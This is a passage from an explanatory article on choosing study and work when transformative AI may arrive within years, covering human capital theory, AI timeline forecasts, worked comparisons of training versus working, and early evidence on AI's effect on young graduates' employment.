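# Choosing skills, study and work when transformative AI may be a few years away

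## The decision and the ideas it rests on

Career planning under short AI timelines means deciding what to learn, how long to study and where to work when artificial intelligence may take over much of that work within a few years. It draws on labour economics, which has an old and fairly precise theory of when training pays, and on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. The problem is hardest for students and people in their first jobs, because they have the least experience and still have to make their longest commitments.

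Oliver Kuperman (2025), in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?*, put the question to the movement's online forum in February of that year. He was a computer science undergraduate due to graduate in 2028, and a prediction market he cited gave nearly even odds of human-level AI before then. He felt that he already coded worse than ChatGPT, and he expected too many computer science graduates for too few junior jobs. He was seriously considering dropping out or at least switching majors. He also wanted to help make AI safe, but he doubted that he could be a genius researcher, and he could not get a doctorate before 2031. He wondered whether he should donate to a good charity instead.

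Commenters urged Kuperman to slow down. One, who had spent years on a PhD that AI might soon be able to do, strongly discouraged leaving college for almost anyone without an excellent outside offer. The commenter argued that if every applicant can use AI on a work test, the test distinguishes between them less well, and employers may rely more on degrees. Another, David Mathers, looked up the rules of a second forecast Kuperman had cited and found that it would count human-level AI as achieved once a model passed four hard tests, which is much less demanding than doing an office job for a year.

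### What may be coming

Mathers's objection is really about definitions. Kuperman wrote of AGI, artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. For someone planning a career, the more useful term is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society so much that plans made for earlier conditions no longer work. The term is associated with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser gives the original test, which is whether AI brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He says that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. The test concerns AI's effects, so a model that could pass every exam wouldn't meet it if nobody used the model, while AI that remade the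 economy could meet it despite being poor at plumbing. One person's plan can fail long before the whole economy is transformed, so the career definition is a little looser than the grantmaker's.

People with short timelines expect transformative AI within a few years, roughly by 2030. Much of their case rests on automated AI research, in which AI systems research and develop further AI with little human help. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. In a May 2026 interview on its podcast, he said that once an AI agent can do the research, each company has enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, about a thousand times the present workforce. Progress would not be a thousand times faster, because the supply of chips would still limit it. Todd cited an estimate from the research group Forethought that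 five years of progress in one year is quite plausible. At that pace, a student could pick a subject that looked safe in September and find it half automated by the following summer.

As of December 2026, AI has not reached that point, but it has improved a lot since Todd's interview in May, when he described it as very good at software tasks lasting several hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

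### Why training needs years to pay back

A planning horizon is the number of years within which a person wants a choice to bring its benefits. Many early career choices are meant to build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts, reputation and savings that make later work more valuable. According to the EA Forum's reference entry on the subject, the value of career capital is roughly proportional to how much of a career remains. It is therefore worth most at twenty, on the usual assumption that forty working years follow.

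The reasoning behind this is older than any worry about AI. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, treated schooling and training much as an accountant treats a machine, as something a person pays for now and collects on over later years. The price includes the wages that the learner gives up, which make up an important part of the cost of college. Suppose a course costs C in fees and lost wages, and afterwards raises earnings by k a year for n years. At an interest rate r, those raises are worth today

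k × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

and the course pays, in money at least, if this comes to more than C.

An invented example shows how much n matters, even when the teaching is equally good. Suppose a year of study costs $40,000 and raises earnings by $5,000 a year, and the interest rate is 5%. If the raise lasts forty years, it is worth about $86,000 today, more than twice the cost. If the skill loses its value after ten years, the raise is worth about $39,000, slightly less than the cost. If that happens after five years, it is worth about $22,000. The student breaks even if the raise lasts about ten and a half years.

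Becker also considered obsolescence. He used p for the number of years an investment raises earnings, and pointed out that p shrinks as skills go out of date faster. Young people normally have more reason to train than older people because they have more years to benefit from the higher earnings. When p is small, most of that advantage disappears. If p is two years, a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old earn the same return on a course, and only people within two years of retirement do worse. This weakens the usual argument that students should invest heavily in themselves because they are young.

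He also warned that the longer people wait for a return, the less they can know about the conditions when they receive it. He quoted the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought that parents who chose a skilled trade for a child waited nearly a generation for the full results. By then, changes that even the shrewdest people could not foresee might have transformed the trade.

How widely a skill is useful matters too. Becker called training general if it raises a worker's productivity in many firms; one of his examples is a machinist who learned the trade in the army and can use it in steel or aircraft firms. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, as when a new employee learns how one company runs. The distinction settles who pays. Other firms will bid for a worker with general skills, so the firm that trained her cannot keep the benefit, and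 it makes her bear the cost through a low starting wage. If M is what she could produce without taking time out to learn, and C is the full cost of training her, her wage during training is

W = M − C

With specific training, the firm loses its investment if she quits and she loses hers if the firm lays her off. The two therefore tend to share the cost and the return. If the firm collects a fraction a of the return, her wage is

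W = M − (1 − a)C

Career advisers now also call skills "specific" if they are useful in only one occupation or with one technology. This includes some training that Becker called general, such as that of a doctor who trains at one hospital and can work at others. Her training protects her against a bad employer, but not against AI taking over her specialism in every hospital at once. For that she would need skills that carry over to other occupations, but Becker noted that investments that pay off in several activities are harder to find than specialised ones.

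There is decent evidence that people train less when they expect fewer years of return. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people at risk of Huntington disease, an inherited neurological disorder that shortens life. Among people who started with identical odds of having the disease, those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and job training than those who did not. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was around 1.0, so a 10% shorter expected life went with roughly 10% less demand for college. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Huntington disease also reduces the number of years a person has to pay for, whereas a student whose skills lose their value at thirty may have another fifty years of living expenses.

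### Livelihood and contribution

In his post, Kuperman worries about whether he will find work and whether he can help with AI safety, two concerns that are easy to confuse. The first is about livelihood, which means securing an income and a tolerable life for oneself whatever happens. The second is about contribution, which means improving how the AI transition goes for everyone.

A student who expects automated AI research around 2029 could train as an electrician and work on data centres, or she could go into AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. If she cares mainly about livelihood, the trade has several advantages. Robotics trails software, newcomers need time to retrain, and wages for data-centre electricians in Virginia have already risen sharply, as Todd mentioned in his interview. Safety research is done on a computer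 and closely resembles the work that AI companies most want to automate. If she cares mainly about contribution, safety research ranks higher because it is most needed before and during the transition. Even if the job disappears after three years, it may still be the best use of her time until then.

Todd thinks the conflict is milder than this, at least in the near term. When AI does part of a job, the remaining part becomes the bottleneck and gains value. Pay in AI research could therefore keep rising until quite late, and people could switch afterwards. He also wouldn't tell a student who could go into consulting to become a plumber, because the pay gap is still large and may take a long time to close. That seems sensible for the next few years.

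Todd is less convincing about the long run. He doubts that anyone needs to look for work that will resist automation for forty years, since by then either AI will have caused a catastrophe or society will be 100 or 1,000 times richer and will meet people's material needs. When his interviewer replied that somebody would first have to sort out inequality, Todd answered that ordinary people would end up worse off than now only if inequality grew enormously, with no redistribution at all. That may be true eventually, but the danger for a student comes earlier, in a period when AI has undercut her occupation and none of the new wealth has reached her.

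Some people pursue the two aims under different assumptions about the future. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens, describes doing this in *Personal AI Planning*. At work he plans for more powerful AI, which he expects to speed up computational detection more than partnerships and to make historical data more valuable. At home he saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead and raises his children for something like the world of the recent past. He concedes that from one perspective this makes no sense, but argues that most futures with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad. If he is right, his household plans mainly have to work in the futures that stay fairly ordinary.

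A doctorate in 2031 might help Kuperman earn a good living if AI progress is slow. If progress is fast, it may come too late for him to contribute much beyond any useful research he does along the way. Giving money lets him separate earning a living from contributing, because he can earn money wherever he can and pay someone else to do the safety work.

### How one organisation's advice changed

Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and did not know what to do with their careers. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation writes for people who have options and enough security to make helping the world one of their main goals, so its advice may fit less well for someone whose first concern is next year's rent.

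About ten years before 2025, 80,000 Hours told readers to learn to code and go into data science. Demand grew rapidly soon afterwards, and those who followed the advice did well. In 2025, its *How not to lose your job to AI* listed the same skills among those with an uncertain future, even though data science employment was still growing quickly. The advice had become doubtful in about a quarter of the 80,000-hour career that the organisation is named after.

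80,000 Hours changed its mind much faster about doctorates. In February 2024, its *Our new series on building skills* said that whether to do a PhD in machine learning does not depend much on one's AI timelines. Thirteen months later, its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* called AGI by 2030 plausible, suggested that readers consider work that brings results sooner, and said the new strategy was a bet that might fail. The 2025 jobs article then urged caution about starting long training such as a PhD or medicine. One of its grounds for going ahead anyway was a belief that AI progress will be slower, so the decision now depended partly on timelines. 80,000 Hours still thought that most students should finish college.

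In 2026 Todd published a book of career advice, also called *80,000 Hours*, and some people joked that he should have called it *8,000 Hours*. He argued for much more urgency than he would have ten years earlier, but rejected the idea that most people should act as if only the next three years matter. The organisation 80,000 Hours has kept its name. It says that even someone with only 20,000 hours left should use them well, and it expects many careers to stay relevant long after transformative AI arrives.

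## Turning a forecast of AI progress into a planning horizon

The student who pays $40,000 for a year of study needs her higher earnings to last about ten and a half years. That may depend on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about the date by decades. But she can still work out how late AI would have to arrive for her plan to succeed, and then consider how likely that is.

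### Three scenarios

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios. In the short one, people at the leading AI companies are right, so an automated AI researcher exists within a couple of years and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the medium scenario, the companies have overlooked some bottlenecks and growth in computing power slows a little, so the automated researcher comes in the early 2030s. In the long scenario, adding computing power fairly soon becomes too expensive for the current approach to continue, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

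Todd left it to each person to decide how likely these are, but he reported other people's odds. Jack Clark of Anthropic had recently argued for a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, and Todd thought many people inside the AI companies held similar views. Todd visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February and was shocked when many of the forecasters whose records he rated most highly told him there could be a 10% chance of it happening that year. In August, one adviser on AI policy careers also gave odds of about 10% for the next twelve months.

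Some forecasters greatly shortened their AI timelines in November. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

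These are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and its effect on jobs may come later. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He still took self-improving AI seriously and expected jobs to become radically different. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggested one cause of delay in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Even an extraordinarily intelligent AI might start out like a brilliant new graduate, without experience, knowledge of the firm or the trust of its staff. Ord thought it could take six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

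A person with both aims therefore needs two dates. The date for contribution is roughly when AI takes over AI research or becomes too powerful to correct, because work on making it safe has to come before then. The date for livelihood is when employers start using AI in place of people in her occupation. This may come years after the first date, or before it if AI already does her job well.

### How well people have forecast AI

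Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen would have been fairly accurate.

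Todd's own forecasts had been too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He blames two mistakes. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to its old pace, and he read benchmark scores too literally. Near the bottom of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can quickly become a high one.

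The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that included a question about when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous and each carry a large prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

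Most forecasters, Todd among them, correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The forecasting record is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to grow faster than most people predict, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon people will lose work.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and by August four of the five with a verdict had missed. Five is a tiny sample, and prominent predictions tend to be extreme. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By June 2026, AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026).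 The coding prediction was therefore early and too broad, roughly as Todd's rule for company leaders would suggest.

Todd's scoring covers only 18 months and mostly concerns benchmarks and revenue. A forecaster can underestimate how quickly test scores will rise and still expect AI to be able to run a research lab sooner than it will, because nobody knows what score that would take. Ord made this point to Wiblin, saying that each time AI masters a benchmark, there may be one or ten more layers of ability still to come.

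### How fast the forecasts move

Even the people who follow the evidence most closely keep changing their timelines. In mid-January 2026, the best AI model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, guessed then that by the end of the year the best model would complete about half of the tasks that take 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though this measurement was very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her forecast much too conservative.

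The AI Futures Project revised its views several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although one is harder to build than an automated programmer.

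The biggest cause of the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times faster than it would be without AI's help. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in their most aggressive model.

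That is a lot to base on one report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The report is a good reason to give the short scenario more probability, but not to drop the other two. Forecasts will change by this much many times during a four-year degree, so a student needs a plan that makes sense both before and after each change.

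### Planning for a range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord argues that most people should stop looking for a single date and spread their probability for when transformative AI will arrive over a wide range of years. His first reason is that very smart and informed people disagree, so anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. His second is that the experts are very unsure themselves.

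Kokotajlo is a good example because he is one of the best-known people who expect AI soon. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculated that this forecast gave a 28% chance of such AI arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term because it was the most likely would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

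Ord's range is wider. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and will already be doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He chose this threshold because most plans that come to fruition after it would be seriously disrupted.

A range like this can help someone judge a particular project. Ord gave AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book needs to have much effect. Writing another book therefore kept about 80% of the value it would have had if AI weren't coming at all, though he had previously thought there was no time left to write one. The student can do the same calculation for her ten and a half years. She has a slightly better than even chance of getting them on Ord's numbers, and a much lower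 chance on the November forecasts.

Ord's appeal to expert disagreement looks weaker after Todd's scoring. Averaging the experts makes sense when nobody can tell which of them are better, but over those 18 months the people who expected fast progress did better. Ord's case for a long tail holds up better, because it depends on things that could not be tested in 18 months. For example, companies can't keep redirecting existing chips to AI forever. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord also argued that recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and let the model try again. An AI that learned to run a café by the same method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even the November forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will not exist by the end of 2027.

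Ord worries that people will hear "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. He compares AI to a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early and earthworks in case it comes late. He does not think each person has to prepare for both, since people who want to improve the AI transition can divide the work, with some aiming at 2028 and others at 2040. Dividing the work is sensible for people deciding how to contribute, but it doesn't help them earn a living, because a student who plans for the wrong date gets no income from someone else having planned for the right one.

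### Whether to act as if time is short

Someone who wants to contribute also has to consider leverage, or how much difference a given amount of work makes. There is a strong argument that leverage is highest if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and society will be less prepared. It is also easier to design work for 2028, when the companies and politicians will be mostly the same as today, than for 2035. Todd described this view in the 80,000 Hours interview, along with its conclusion that people should act as if the short scenario were true. If the medium scenario happens instead, they can do something else then, provided they haven't closed off too many options.

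In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, written eight days after METR's report, Jurkovic (2026) proposed nearly the shortest planning horizon possible. Jurkovic gave a median date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 and argued that people in AI safety without technical roles should choose work likely to produce results within six to twelve months. The suggestions included pressing AI companies, or California's state government, to pause development or slow it sharply. This may be right for people who already work in the field, but a second-year student with no contacts in Sacramento could spend most of the twelve months learning how the legislature works.

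Todd's reply to the leverage argument starts with that student. If AGI comes in 2029, she may not even have graduated and can do little about it, but she may be able to do a great deal if it comes later. Todd compared a fresh graduate with someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government, and guessed that the second person could help 10 or 100 times more. A gain that large could justify betting on the medium scenario, even though she might arrive too late.

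Ord made a similar calculation with Wiblin. The risk that AI comes first might reduce the expected impact of a five-year project by a fifth or even half, but this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. He thinks people are too afraid of feeling like a "chump" when years of work become obsolete, and that the feeling doesn't show they chose badly. The conclusion holds even on much shorter timelines, since a project with ten times the impact still does more good after losing 80% of its value.

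The multiplier is much less certain. Todd's figure is for ten years of work, but his medium scenario is only about four to eight years away. If ability grows tenfold in ten years at a steady percentage rate, it grows a little over threefold in the first five. A student who uses the full factor of ten to justify a plan for 2032 is therefore counting years of work she won't have done by then. Many people also never reach the influential post.

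Todd's compromise is to aim a little later than the short scenario. A person's ability to help rises with time while leverage falls, and he said that the best year to aim for is where the two curves cross. Taken literally this doesn't quite work, because ability and leverage have no common unit and one could move the crossing point by changing the scale. The thing to maximise is ability multiplied by leverage. If ability grows by a fraction g each year and leverage falls by a fraction d, aiming a year later helps as long as

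(1 + g) × (1 − d) > 1

If ability grows tenfold over ten years, or about 26% a year, building it is worth the wait unless leverage falls by more than about 21% a year. If ability grows a hundredfold, the limit is about 37%. Nobody has measured how fast leverage falls, and it could fall sharply in a single year if governments took an interest. Todd's advice is easier to use, and says that young people should usually focus on the medium scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from building career capital, can concentrate on the short one.

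Ord had analysed the same trade-off twelve years earlier, in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project on when an hour's work on threats to humanity's survival does the most good. He thought one reason to wait was that people see the distant future less clearly. Someone who starts early may work on the wrong risk, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway. But some work is worth more when done early. Changing a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, early education leaves more years to use it, and an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has many stages that must be done in order, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

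In 2014 a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. With decades left to prepare, Ord recommended building skills, money and influence first and leaving most direct research until later. He guessed that specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. By his reasoning, the balance has since shifted towards direct work, because the dangers are easier to see and recruits have less time to recruit others. The case for education has weakened less for a 20-year-old than for the field as a whole, because she has barely started building her skills.

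Todd's own history is a warning against waiting too long. In 2015 or 2016 his organisation published what he called a mini call to action on AI, but he carried on building the effective altruism movement. He now almost wishes he had followed the advice. Many of those who did now hold senior roles in safety teams, nonprofits and governments, so direct work was evidently good training too.

### Two plans compared

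An invented example shows how to combine the probabilities with the leverage argument. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 3, 8 or 25 years, and only work done before then counts. Plan A is to start work now and produce one unit of useful work a year. Plan B is to train for four years, producing nothing, and then produce three units a year.

| AI arrives in | Plan A produces | Plan B produces | Advantage of B |
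|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 8 years | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| 25 years | 25 | 63 | +38 |

The plans produce the same amount if AI arrives in six years. Plan A produces more if it arrives sooner, and plan B produces more if it arrives later. But the student can't choose just by checking whether her median date is more than six years away, because B gains far more from a late arrival than it loses from an early one. Suppose the probabilities of the short, medium and long scenarios are 30%, 35% and 35%. Plan A then produces 12.45 units on average and B produces 26.25. Even if the probabilities are 55%, 35% and 10%, so that AI probably arrives before B's training ends, B produces 10.5 units on average and A produces 6.95.

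Leverage can reverse this. Let a unit of work count three times as much in the medium scenario as in the long one, and w times as much in the short one. Plan A is then better if

p(short) × w × 3 > p(medium) × 3 × 4 + p(long) × 1 × 38

With probabilities of 30/35/35, w has to exceed about 19, but with 55/35/10 the threshold is only about 5. Ord would presumably put less than 30% on the short scenario, and some of the November forecasters would put more than 55% on it. Two people could therefore agree that early work is worth, say, ten times the long-scenario value and still be right to choose different plans.

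Much of B's advantage comes from the long scenario, where its graduates have 21 years to use their training. If someone cares only about work done before an arrival in the next decade, and gives the long scenario no weight, the thresholds fall to about 4.7 and 2.5. The length of the training matters even more. If plan B took two years instead of four, it would equal A in the short scenario and beat it in the other two, so no value of w would make A better. This shows why a shorter route to the same skill is so valuable, though it doesn't settle whether a doctorate can ever be worth its much longer training.

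The example understates plan A's output, because people also learn at work. If A's output doubles to two units a year after the first four years, which is still less than B's, the two plans tie in the medium scenario and B's lead in the long one shrinks from 38 to 17. Plan A then comes out ahead if w exceeds about 7 with the first set of probabilities, or about 1 with the second. So a student choosing between a job and a course should find out how much the job would teach her, which may matter more than spending another month reading forecasts.

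### If a few moments decide most of the impact

So far, every year of work within a scenario has counted equally, but the adviser on policy careers who gave 10% odds in August thinks this is wrong for the years before superintelligence. In an ordinary career, impact builds up fairly steadily, and it makes sense to accept some unproductive years at the start. As AI becomes more powerful, a few short periods may decide most of what a person achieves, and nobody can predict when they will come. The adviser's example is March 2020, when COVID suddenly made pandemic policy urgent. Some of the people who mattered most then had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly.

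This doesn't automatically favour starting work now. If such openings come at random and at a steady rate, someone who is in place for twice as many years will meet twice as many of them on average, so the original calculation still applies, but with more luck involved. The result changes if the openings cluster shortly before AI arrives. Suppose only the final year before arrival counts. Plan A then produces one unit in every scenario, while B produces nothing in the short scenario and three units in each of the others. With the same weights as before, A comes out ahead if w exceeds about 9 with the first set of probabilities, or about 4 with the second. Early work needs less extra leverage here because B no longer accumulates 21 years of output in the long scenario.

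The adviser also says that many people in policy have gone from knowing very little to being a leading expert on some narrow question within twelve months. Many of the questions are so new that nobody has worked on them for more than a couple of years. If this is typical, a year of focused work could provide much of the training, so the choice between A and B is partly a false one. But people notice those who succeed quickly and tend not to hear about those who tried the same thing and failed.

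### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that Plan B always succeeds once the training is over, but a trainee may drop out, fail to find a suitable job, or find that AI has taken over the skill several years before it transforms anything else. If only half of trainees reached three units a year and the rest ended up at one, B's average output after training would be two units a year, and the break-even date would move from six years to eight. On the other hand, students can do useful work while they train, and skills or savings may keep some value after AI arrives. The student can also change plans when she learns more, which is a reason to prefer the plan that is easier to leave. The weights are guesses, so a student should try several before she relies on the answer.

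The example applies much less well to earning a living. Earnings are not worth several times more merely because AI arrives early, so there is little reason to use w, and without it plan B had the higher average under both forecasts. The relevant arrival is also the later one, when employers actually replace people in her occupation, so training has more time to pay off. On averages alone, then, the same forecast can favour starting work at once if her aim is AI safety and training first if her aim is income. But she has to pay rent every month in whichever scenario actually happens. In the short scenario, plan B leaves her with four years of fees, no earnings, and a skill she may never get to sell. A student with savings or parents who can help may be able to take that risk. One who is borrowing the whole cost might reasonably choose the plan with the lower average.

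## What AI has done to first jobs so far

A student who wants to know when employers in her occupation will start replacing people with AI can look first at the youngest workers. Fairlie and Wu (2026) point out in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that firms often cut hiring before they lay anyone off, so people looking for their first job may feel a fall in demand first.

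American graduates have had a harder time lately. The New York Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019. By the third quarter it had fallen to 5.2%, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs* (2026). But 42.5% of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning they worked in occupations that typically don't require a degree. Underemployment had also reached that level at the end of 2025, which was then the highest since 2020 in the New York Fed series.

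AI can't be the whole explanation for high unemployment among new graduates. Their unemployment rate used to be lower than the average worker's, and Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the reversal to early 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate*, reported 7.8% unemployment for computer engineering, as we might expect if AI were the cause, but also 7.9% for anthropology, which AI doesn't readily explain. To isolate AI's effect, researchers have to compare jobs that it can do with jobs that it can't.

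### How researchers score jobs for AI exposure

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do, or how much people already use it there. The most common score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, who published it in 2024. They took a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. For each task they had people, and also OpenAI's GPT-4, judge whether a language model could halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Let E1 be the share of tasks for which the model alone would be enough, and E2 the share for which somebody would first have to build more software around it. The score is then

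β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four of them in E1, four in E2 and two out of reach, scores 0.6.

A high score means that AI could save a lot of time, but employers may not have bought the software, and those that do may produce more rather than employ fewer people. Researchers therefore also use records of what people do with AI. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index of how many requests to its model, Claude, concern the tasks of each occupation. The index separates automation, where the user hands over the whole task, from complementary use, where the user works on it with the model. It covers only one company's customers.

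### The 19% gap

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) combined these scores with records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

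They found no sign of mass job losses among workers of all ages combined. Employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, every 100 of them would have become 110, but in fact they became 89, which is 19% fewer than 110. So 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers, and it doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. About 57% of this age group started out in the exposed occupations, so for every 1,000 young workers the numbers changed roughly like this:

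| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 |

Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows that the number of young software developers and customer service representatives has dropped a lot, while the number of older ones has grown. Among home health aides, whose work involves physical care and personal contact, the youngest group has grown fastest.

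The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not start leaving or losing them faster than other young people. In a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, human resources executives similarly say they see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and in hiring that firms avoid. Starting salaries for young people are not obviously related to exposure, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares.

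Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's index to compare kinds of AI use. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation, holding the other measures of AI use constant. The link weakened steadily with age. Complementary use showed no such link for young workers and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for people over 40. Young workers' employment also fell furthest behind in the states where people use Claude most. These patterns are the best evidence that AI itself is involved, because there is no particular reason to expect a general slump in office work to follow the way people use a chatbot.

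The paper suggests that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. The idea is plausible, but the evidence on codified knowledge is weak, because the pattern for young workers is no longer statistically significant after controlling for how many people in each occupation went to college.

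The decline has continued since June, though slowly. *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson's summary for ADP, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline, while in the least exposed jobs it was flat. The gap was slightly wider for people aged 26 to 30, whose employment fell 2.1% in the exposed jobs and grew 1.8% in the least exposed. Some people who couldn't get an exposed job at 23 may still not have one at 27.

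### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused. They give three main reasons for caution.

The gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI was already changing before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and since mid-2020 they have lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 the gap was roughly what it had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came afterwards, so the end of the pandemic boom can't explain the whole decline. Still, demand for young office workers can evidently change by more than ten points without generative AI.

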